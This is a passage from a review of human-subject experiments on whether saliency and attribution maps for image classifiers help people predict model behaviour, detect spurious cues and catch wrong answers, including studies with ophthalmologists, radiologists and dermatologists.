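The husky task used the InceptionV1 network that relied on snow or grass. The network misclassified half the pictures, so a person who simply named the animal would score 50%. By the third round, people without maps had reached 62.9%, and people who had trained with Grad-CAM had reached 84.1%. The maps of conspicuous areas gave no benefit, so the gain must have come from information about the network. This is strong evidence that an attribution map can teach people a rule that they then apply to new pictures on their own.

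The conditions were favourable, however. The network had one dominant fault that affected every picture, and participants chose between only two answers. They had also practised inferring a network's rule from maps, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice session.

In the second task, a network separated two plant families by their leaves. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to discover finer features, such as the veins or the edge. Maps helped again, but the ranking of the methods changed. The plain gradient, which had one of the two lowest scores on huskies, tied for the highest on leaves. Participants with Grad-CAM maps no longer scored significantly higher than those without maps.

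Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the feature explains this reversal. Snow fills a large area, which Grad-CAM covers with one patch but a gradient map breaks up into scattered dots. A leaf vein is much thinner than a cell of Grad-CAM's grid, but a gradient map can trace it. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, though it fits how the methods work. If the explanation is right, no single method is best for every fault, and a user who doesn't yet know the fault can't tell which method to choose.

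### When people need to know what, not where

The third task used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half the pictures shown were ones it had misclassified. People without maps correctly predicted about 60% of its answers, and no group given maps from any of the six methods did significantly better.

Colin and colleagues considered three explanations. The maps might have been less faithful on the fox task, or too complicated to read, but automatic measures of faithfulness and complexity didn't distinguish that task from the others. The third explanation is that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. People can easily tell highlighted snow from highlighted grass, but one fox's highlighted ear may look much like another's.

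To test this, the researchers cut out the patches that each method ranked highest and automatically scored how similar the patches from the two classes looked. The scores, where higher means more similar, were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across methods and tasks, maps tended to help less when the patches looked more similar.

The results on leaves complicate this explanation. The patches that Integrated Gradients highlighted on leaves had a similarity score of 0.411, at least as high as for any method on the foxes, but those maps significantly improved people's predictions. A high similarity score therefore doesn't rule out a benefit. Another possible explanation is that the foxes offered no simple rule to learn. The husky network followed a rule that people could learn from 15 examples, whereas a network that confuses two kinds of fox may do so for many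 unrelated reasons. Colin and colleagues tested only one such pair of classes, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. A good test would be to show people what the network detected in each region, as well as the maps, and see whether their predictions about the foxes improved.

### Comparing three methods without a no-map group

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME, using answers from 166 graduates in information and communication technology who each saw maps from one method. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the network was right about that class. They then judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

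| Maps | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, but it beat guided backpropagation only on the estimates of accuracy. The researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best, because they thought people see edges more readily than surfaces.

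The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. There is some reason to doubt that they did. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

Grad-CAM's advantage may also come partly from how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid the Grad-CAM heatmap over a clearly visible photograph and the LIME map over a faint one, and they showed the guided backpropagation map with no photograph behind it. All participants saw the original photograph directly above the map, but only those with LIME or guided backpropagation had to match the two by eye. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

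Despite these differences, participants in all three groups reported about the same trust and satisfaction. Satisfaction with Grad-CAM averaged 3.98 out of 5, even though more than a third of the predictions were wrong. A developer who collected only ratings would have concluded that the maps worked well.

### Do automatic scores predict the benefit?

Deletion, insertion or a similar score could replace slow and expensive experiments with people only if it predicted utility. Colin and colleagues compared three faithfulness scores with utility and found that all three predicted it poorly. On huskies and leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the best by deletion, and the overall relationship was weak and possibly negative. The comparison had only 12 points, from six methods on two tasks, which is too few to establish that better deletion scores go with less useful maps.

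Kares and colleagues used seven scores, and again the method that did best on the most scores was not the one that helped people most. Guided backpropagation did best on four, including deletion and the share of the map inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM did best on two and LIME on one. This should worry anyone who relies on such scores, because Nie, Zhang and Patel showed that guided backpropagation mostly recovers the input image.

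The researchers also checked within each group whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its maps had better scores. The relationship was significant in 12 of 21 combinations of score and method, but in seven of these, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly went with better estimates, although such instability gives a map a worse score. Deletion and the share inside the box were the only scores whose significant relationships all went in the expected direction.

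These results are probably less certain than the significance tests suggest, because there were only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If one class was easy to estimate because the network was almost always right about it, everyone in the group would do well on that class, and any unusual property of its maps would seem to have helped them. This could produce many significant relationships in contradictory directions, as found here.

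The automatic scores are poor measures of faithfulness, so neither experiment shows that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. But no automatic score has predicted the benefit to people reliably enough to replace an experiment.

### Deciding whether to release a faulty network

Testers often don't know what might be wrong with a network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's answers and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. One network was sound. In the other conditions, the network had learned to rely on the background, had been trained on wrong labels, had random weights in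 its top layer, or received breeds it had not been trained on.

People rejected the network trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected the network with the random top layer and the one that was shown unknown breeds. But they said they did so mainly because the answers were wrong, which they could see without a map.

The network that relied on the background was a better test of the maps. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound network. With Integrated Gradients, both networks had a median rating of 3. Most participants said the maps had not highlighted the part they expected, so many noticed the sign of the fault, but some still recommended the network. In a separate automatic test on birds and dogs, the maps clearly highlighted backgrounds that the network relied on, so maps can contain this information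 even when people hesitate to act on it.

The reported results include no group without maps, so we can't tell from them how much the maps added. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may have relied on the model's answers because they could recognise the dogs. Someone who can't read X-rays couldn't rely on the answers in this way when testing a network for X-rays.

A later experiment added a group that saw no explanations. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants, but not others, that the network might rely on a spurious cue, which is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale from 1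 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a class's score depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. The last method ranks training pictures by how strongly they influenced the model's result on a given picture.

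Only people who had a warning and used TCAV tended to reject the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad maps were ineffective with or without a warning. Among people without a warning, though, the maps lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, a result the researchers mark as statistically significant. The maps seem to have made these people less sure about the network, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who is unsure may still approve the network.

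The warning didn't change the median for SmoothGrad. But these medians are a crude measure. Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the faulty network even scored higher than the sound one.

### Tags, blur and false alarms

The type of cue also matters. In automatic tests, the same researchers trained networks on pictures with one of three added cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty so that a network could recognise that age group by the tag alone. They then used the structural similarity index to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

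| Method | Tag, hand X-rays | Blur, hand X-rays | Tag, dogs | Blur, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

All four methods did far worse on blur. The researchers had blurred the background, a definite area that an ideal map could still highlight. But blur removes edges, and maps of this kind often follow edges. Even with a perfect map, a viewer who saw the background highlighted could not tell whether the network was using the blur, the colour of the grass or the furniture behind the dog.

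The good scores for the tag are weaker evidence than they seem, because the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it. On dog pictures with a tag, the gradient maps of one such network matched the ideal tag map with a score of 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.71 for the network that did rely on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have wrongly concluded that the first network relied on it. Clark and colleagues found much the same with their watermarks.

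Anyone who already suspects the tag can test for it more directly, without a map. The researchers used this test to decide which networks were faulty. They added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the class that went with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. The test's results are much clearer than those from the maps.

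Maps might be more useful for raising a suspicion in the first place. They would then have to look odd even on pictures without the cue, since a user who doesn't know about the cue may never examine a picture that has it. On such pictures, the maps of faulty and sound networks had similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal an unknown cue. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so most of these maps differed between the networks. But a tester who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't show which one comes from the faulty network.

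*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. Such a score can show that the explanations contain enough information to detect the fault, but testing whether users would notice it requires an experiment with people.

These results suggest that a map works best when the fault occupies a visible region, the region appears in the pictures that people examine, and its content is easy to name. The husky network met all three conditions. Nobody told the participants about the snow, so prior knowledge isn't always necessary, but the background that the network used was visible in every picture. A tag that appears in only a few pictures meets the conditions only if the user knows to look for it. A colour cast, a texture or a blur may not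 meet them even when the user knows to look for it.

### A map designed to give the answer away

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether a map that encodes the right answer helps people choose it. They used two ResNet-18 networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels and the other on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples and then chose which network was more likely to be right about each new picture. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring a large rectangle in a picture would change one network's answer.

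Some participants had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Others had "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules without any attribution method. When a network reported a bus or train, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle if there was one and some other object if there wasn't. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' maps always indicated the right choice. Half the groups with maps had them only for the examples, and half also had them during the test.

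| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. People who had SmoothGrad maps throughout came closest to a significant difference, but they did worse than the group without maps, choosing the better network 48.9% of the time (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083).

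These results are weak evidence that maps are useless, because the seven groups had only about six people each. The 67.8% in the first row is 61 right answers out of 90, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. The 31-point gap between the two SmoothGrad groups is hard to explain except by chance or a strong tendency to misread maps during the test.

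The oracle maps did not produce a clear benefit, which suggests that a map can contain the answer in a simple form without making it obvious to the viewer. Participants had to work out the code for themselves, and they interpreted it very differently. One concluded that a network looked for "long horizontal smears".

Participants' written descriptions of the networks suggest that maps can also distract people. In the blur task, a network that detected no bus or train in the original picture generally detected none in the blurred one. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Some of the others wrote elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. In the first task, however, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned how a network responded to cars, compared with 16.7% of people without maps. Im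 and colleagues found no matching improvement in people's choices, so describing a fault did not clearly help people predict its effects.

### Examples as a rival to explanations

People can learn a lot about a network just from pictures and its answers. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, the group without maps improved from 70.1% to 78.6% on the leaves over the three rounds. A map is therefore useful only if it helps users learn more than they would from examples alone.

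*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of explanation with a simple display of various pictures and the network's answers, in an experiment with 240 people. Concept-based explanations describe the network's features through groups of examples, and counterfactual explanations are altered versions of a picture that change the network's answer. Both are meant to show what a network uses and not just where it is in the picture. The study did not test attribution maps. The researchers generated synthetic pictures so that they could control which attributes influenced the network, and asked participants to identify those attributes.

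People did better with the baseline than with the concept-based explanations. Counterfactual explanations did about as well as the baseline overall and helped people identify some attributes more accurately. Showing people what the model's evidence is, instead of where in the image it lies, therefore does not guarantee a benefit, which matters for methods such as *FaCT* that add concepts to B-cos maps. When a fault involves colour or texture, an altered picture has an advantage over any attribution map because it can change that property everywhere in the image and show the viewer the result.

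## Experiments on catching wrong answers and making better decisions

Someone who uses a classifier at work usually wants to know whether its answer about the picture in front of them is right. Predicting its answers to other pictures, as people did in the husky experiment, is at most a step towards that. In the experiments below, a person sees a picture, the model's answer and usually a map, then accepts or rejects the answer or makes their own decision. The researchers measure how often the person is right.

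### How a map can raise acceptance but not accuracy

A person can accept a wrong answer, which is called over-reliance, or reject a right one. A map that makes every answer look more convincing increases over-reliance but reduces rejections of right answers, so the total number of mistakes can stay the same. In this invented example, the model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
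|---|---|---|---|
| Without a map | 70 | 50 | 70 + 50 = 120 (60%) |
| With a map | 80 | 60 | 80 + 40 = 120 (60%) |

The person with the map accepts ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 60%. The map would be useful only if it widened the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is 20 points in both rows.

The result also depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 160 times out of 200 and the acceptance rates stay the same, people's accuracy rises from 66% without the map to 72% with it, even though the map hasn't helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who accepted every answer would score 80%. If the model is right only 40 times out of 200, the same map lowers people's accuracy from 54% to 48%.

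Researchers can make a map look helpful or harmful by their choice of pictures. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because it tested only correct AI advice. Any increase in agreement with the AI therefore counted as an improvement, and the study could not detect over-reliance.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people without special training to judge a ResNet-34's answers. About half of them saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the network's answer and its confidence (the probability it gave to that answer). Before each question, they read a short definition of the class and saw three typical training pictures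 of it.

One group in each half got nothing more. Other groups also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. Another group saw maps from a program that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier. Instead of a map, the last group saw the photograph's "nearest neighbours", the three training pictures of the predicted class that most resembled it in the network's internal features.

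The table covers unaltered photographs, for which half the network's answers were right by design.

| Shown with the answer | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong accepted | ImageNet: accuracy | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted | Dogs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
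| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 79.0% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Conspicuous objects | 83.8% | 39.6% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 76.6% | 79.6% | 67.0% | 56.7% |

Grad-CAM on dogs closely matches the invented example. People accepted right answers 2.7 points more often and wrong answers 2.2 points more often, and accuracy hardly changed. Extremal perturbation did worse, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 9 points and of right answers by only 4. Only nearest neighbours on ImageNet clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

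Over-reliance was worst when the network was confident and wrong. On dog images, people accepted 74% of these wrong answers when they saw only the confidence score, 80% with Grad-CAM, and 85% with extremal perturbation.

The experiment also included adversarial photographs, whose pixels the researchers had changed very slightly to make the network misclassify them. With these included, two thirds of the network's answers were wrong. On dogs, people who saw only confidence scores were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% with Grad-CAM, 57.2% with nearest neighbours and 56.7% with extremal perturbation. The last two results were significantly worse than having no explanation. Every group did worse than the roughly 67% they would have scored by rejecting every answer.

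Nguyen and colleagues conclude that maps hurt people's performance on dog photographs. Their data support this for extremal perturbation but not for Grad-CAM, because the Grad-CAM group did not differ significantly from the group without maps. They also found that on unaltered dog photographs, a simple rule that accepts any answer above a fixed confidence beat people both with and without maps, so the maps can't explain that gap.

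On ImageNet, people with Grad-CAM did only 0.7 points better than people with confidence scores in the evenly balanced set. The advantage grew to 4 points when the researchers reweighted the results to match an ordinary mix of photographs, in which most answers are right and confident. With that weighting, people with Grad-CAM were right 88.8% of the time, people with confidence scores 84.8%, and the confidence rule 80.8%.

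Most of the four-point gain comes from confident right answers, which people accepted 92.2% of the time without a map and 98.0% with Grad-CAM. Each group judged only about 100 such photographs, so the difference is about eight mistakes versus two. The maps of conspicuous objects also beat the confidence rule by roughly 6 points or more, although they contain no information about the classifier. Part of Grad-CAM's gain may therefore come from any overlay that draws attention to the main object.

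Some of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable. The researchers considered the official label debatable for about 63% of the medium-confidence photographs that people who saw nearest neighbours misjudged.

A smaller experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar ranking. The six who used nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who used Grad-CAM. Rejecting every answer from the classifier would have scored about 65%. The gap between the groups is uncertain because they were so small, and there was no comparison group without explanations. Still, familiarity with attribution methods did not obviously make the maps more useful.

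### Convincing maps for wrong answers

In the dog experiment, people could use the breed name and their own knowledge of dogs. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) left out the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Its 19 experiments, with 50 people each, used photographs of birds and ImageNet objects.

The researchers tested Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores small patches of the picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap is part of its computation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with prototypes, which are stored patches from training pictures. In one task, participants saw the explanation for a single answer and judged whether the answer was right.

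| Explanation | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers in every case. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. The experiment shows that the explanations were poor at revealing errors, but not that they caused the trust, because there was no group without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because its members would have had no relevant information. That is a good reason not to compare accuracy, but the group would have shown how often people believe an AI's answer by default.

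In the study's main task, participants saw explanations for four classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct, so a general tendency to say yes could not affect the result. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

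Participants also tried to identify the class the model had chosen. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded for 53.6% of the model's wrong answers, but they were no better than chance at finding the true class. One would expect this from a map that faithfully reflects a mistaken model.

The BagNet results are relevant to B-cos networks because both kinds of map add up to the score they explain. BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so its answer could in principle be worked out from the four heatmaps. On birds, people identified that answer only 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the leading classes looked alike, and people cannot add up colours accurately by eye. Printing each total beside its map would solve this particular task, but that total is the class's score, which a user can be given without a map.

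*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE has participants rate vague qualities on too fine a scale. It also points out that HIVE hides the strength of each prototype match and separates the prototypes by class, although many prototype models don't. These objections weaken the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree more than those for heatmaps.

Participants liked the explanations anyway. On average, they would have given them up only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones, where accepting a wrong answer would do the most damage.

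### Eye specialists and diabetic retinopathy

Clinicians know medical images much better than most people know birds, so they might use maps better. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 photographs of the retina. They graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-level scale. They worked without help, with the model's predicted scores for each grade, or with those scores and a heatmap.

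| Help | Moderate or worse disease detected | Patients without it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The predicted grades account for nearly all of the gain in detection. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease, readers who also saw the heatmap would find about one more case and raise about five more false alarms. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, but they are in the same direction as the results for exact grades, where help that included heatmaps made readers more accurate on eyes with retinopathy and less accurate on eyes without it. The heatmaps may have made readers slightly more willing to diagnose disease.

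In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) give a more favourable account of this work, with nine readers and 1,804 photographs. For eyes with disease, readers chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without assistance, 56.9% with predicted grades, and 61.5% with both predicted grades and heatmaps. In most cases, predicted grades worked just as well without heatmaps. Heatmaps were most useful when the photograph was of poor quality, when the model was uncertain about an eye with disease, and when severe cases had signs that readers often missed, such as scars from earlier laser treatment.

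*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes two successes from the project, both from readers who saw predicted grades without a heatmap. In one, the model gave its highest score to "no retinopathy" but also gave some weight to moderate disease. Two of three ophthalmologists had missed the disease without help. All three who saw the scores graded the eye correctly, because the model's uncertainty was enough to make them look again.

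Readers' expertise also affected how well they did with help. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports that, without help, general ophthalmologists were right 46.3% of the time and retina specialists 62.3%, compared with 57.9% for the algorithm. With help, the generalists matched the algorithm and the specialists outperformed it.

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested an explanation built into the model for the same disease. They used a BagNet trained with a penalty for spreading evidence widely, so its map concentrates on a few small patches. Six ophthalmologists judged whether each of 60 photographs showed any retinopathy, first without help, then with the model's answer and confidence on a different set, and finally with up to 12 boxes around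 the patches with the most evidence. In each set, the model had classified 45 photographs correctly and 15 incorrectly.

| Photographs | No help | Model's answer | Answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The boxes clearly saved time. On mild disease, accuracy was 11.6 points higher with the boxes than with the answer alone, which would be a large benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues base their claim about difficult cases on the comparison with no help, which mixes the effects of the boxes and the answer.

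The model was right on 75% of these photographs by design, so it is also unclear whether the ophthalmologists with boxes did better than the model alone. The researchers found no harm from the boxes when the model was wrong, but that result is based on about 90 judgements per condition. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the paper. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians, such as this one, as having a high risk of bias.

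### Deliberately biased advice

Most of these models made ordinary mistakes, but *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model with a systematic fault. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

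Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see image-based explanations with the models' predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
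|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and explanation | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. With explanations, the loss was 2.3 points smaller (calculated before rounding), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Accuracy therefore stayed below the baseline, but the experiment can't rule out that explanations prevented more than half of the loss. There was also no sign that explanations increased over-reliance, since clinicians who saw them did slightly better with both models.

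The failure occurred even though the fault was visible. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the model and relied on their own judgement. Many may not have known to look for such a fault, since Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. Testers who had to use maps to find an unknown spurious cue had much the same difficulty.

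### Boxes, examples and quick agreement

A 2024 experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. One kind drew boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Each physician read eight cases, and the advice was right in six of them.

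| Explanation | Physicians right when advice was right | Physicians right when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right. The small difference on wrong advice could be due to chance, because each physician saw only two such cases. Overall, physicians who saw boxes were right 75.7% of the time. The advice they saw was right 75.3% of the time, so they did about as well as someone who accepted all of it.

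Physicians also agreed with the advice faster with boxes than with typical X-rays, whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that some of the benefit came from accepting advice without checking it, which saves time but is dangerous if the model is unreliable.

The experiment provides little evidence about attribution methods, however. Expert radiologists made the boxes by hand to imitate a good AI system, so the boxes were probably more precise and medically sensible than most computed maps. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the boxes may have helped, or the typical X-rays may have hindered the participants.

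### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Results on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, are more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system whose explanations resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part. The explanations increased their trust and their confidence in their diagnoses. Higher trust is useful only when the answers are right, and participants in HIVE trusted many explanations, including those for wrong answers.

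In a 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified pictures of melanomas and harmless moles while a device tracked their eye movements. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with a standard AI, a statistically significant gain.

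Calling more moles melanomas wouldn't explain the improvement in balanced accuracy, since it would raise accuracy on melanomas but lower it on harmless moles. The dermatologists could still have improved by accepting more answers from a model that is usually right on both. Separate results for the system's right and wrong answers would settle this. The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. This suggests that they didn't simply accept every answer, though it doesn't show that they disagreed with the AI when it was wrong.

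These explanations also go beyond attribution maps by using detailed concepts from dermatology. The result supports describing the evidence to experts, but only indirectly supports heatmaps, which show where the evidence is.

### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations often fail to improve decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer. Describing the model's reasoning is not enough. If a program reports that 8,051 is not prime, the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 lets anyone check the answer in a minute, but a page about the program's search method is little help. They add that most tasks don't allow such easy checks, whatever the explanation method.

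An attribution map can help a viewer verify an answer only if the highlighted region contains something that settles whether the answer is right, and the viewer can recognise it. Even then, the map adds little if the viewer would have found the region without it. Maps should therefore help most when the evidence is hard to find but easy to recognise.

Diabetic retinopathy fits this description. Its early signs include tiny bulges in blood vessels, which an ophthalmologist can easily overlook in a large photograph but recognise once a box surrounds them. In the BagNet study, 96% of the highlighted regions contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked. The largest apparent gain was on mild disease, although the statistical evidence for it is weak. In the earlier study, heatmaps helped most with poor photographs and signs that readers often missed. This pattern is what the theory predicts.

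The theory also predicts a difference between diseased and healthy eyes. One visible lesion can confirm that an eye is diseased, but no single region can confirm that it is healthy, because a lesion might be elsewhere. Neither study found that maps helped with healthy eyes, and Sayres and colleagues found that accuracy fell.

Viewers can usually recognise everyday objects without a map, so a map adds little. With dog breeds, a highlighted head doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the heads of two similar breeds differ. Nearest neighbours helped on ImageNet but hurt on dogs, as the theory would suggest. They give the viewer something to compare the photograph with, and on ImageNet a wrong class often looked clearly different. On dogs, the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the true one, so the comparison seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

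HIVE is a less useful test of the theory because its participants did not know which class each map was for. They had no claim to verify, so their poor results on wrong answers were almost inevitable.

The biased models are a harder case for the strict form of the theory, because maps can be useful there without verifying any particular answer, at least when the fault is simple. A heatmap that highlights the bones can't confirm a diagnosis of pneumonia, but it does give a reason to distrust the model, and a clinician who acted on it could have avoided most of the harm. Similarly, someone who has learned from maps that the husky network relies on snow can be suspicious of the answer "wolf" whenever there is snow in the image.

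Fok and Weld also distinguish judging reliance by its outcome, which makes accepting a wrong answer always a mistake, from judging it by the person's strategy. Accepting a wrong answer can be part of a sensible strategy, because someone who cannot check a model that is usually right does best to accept its answers, even though some will be wrong. Physicians who quickly agreed with the AI's advice on chest X-rays may have followed a reasonable strategy, since the advice was right three times out of four. The strategy fails when the model becomes less reliable and nothing alerts the user, as happened with the biased models.

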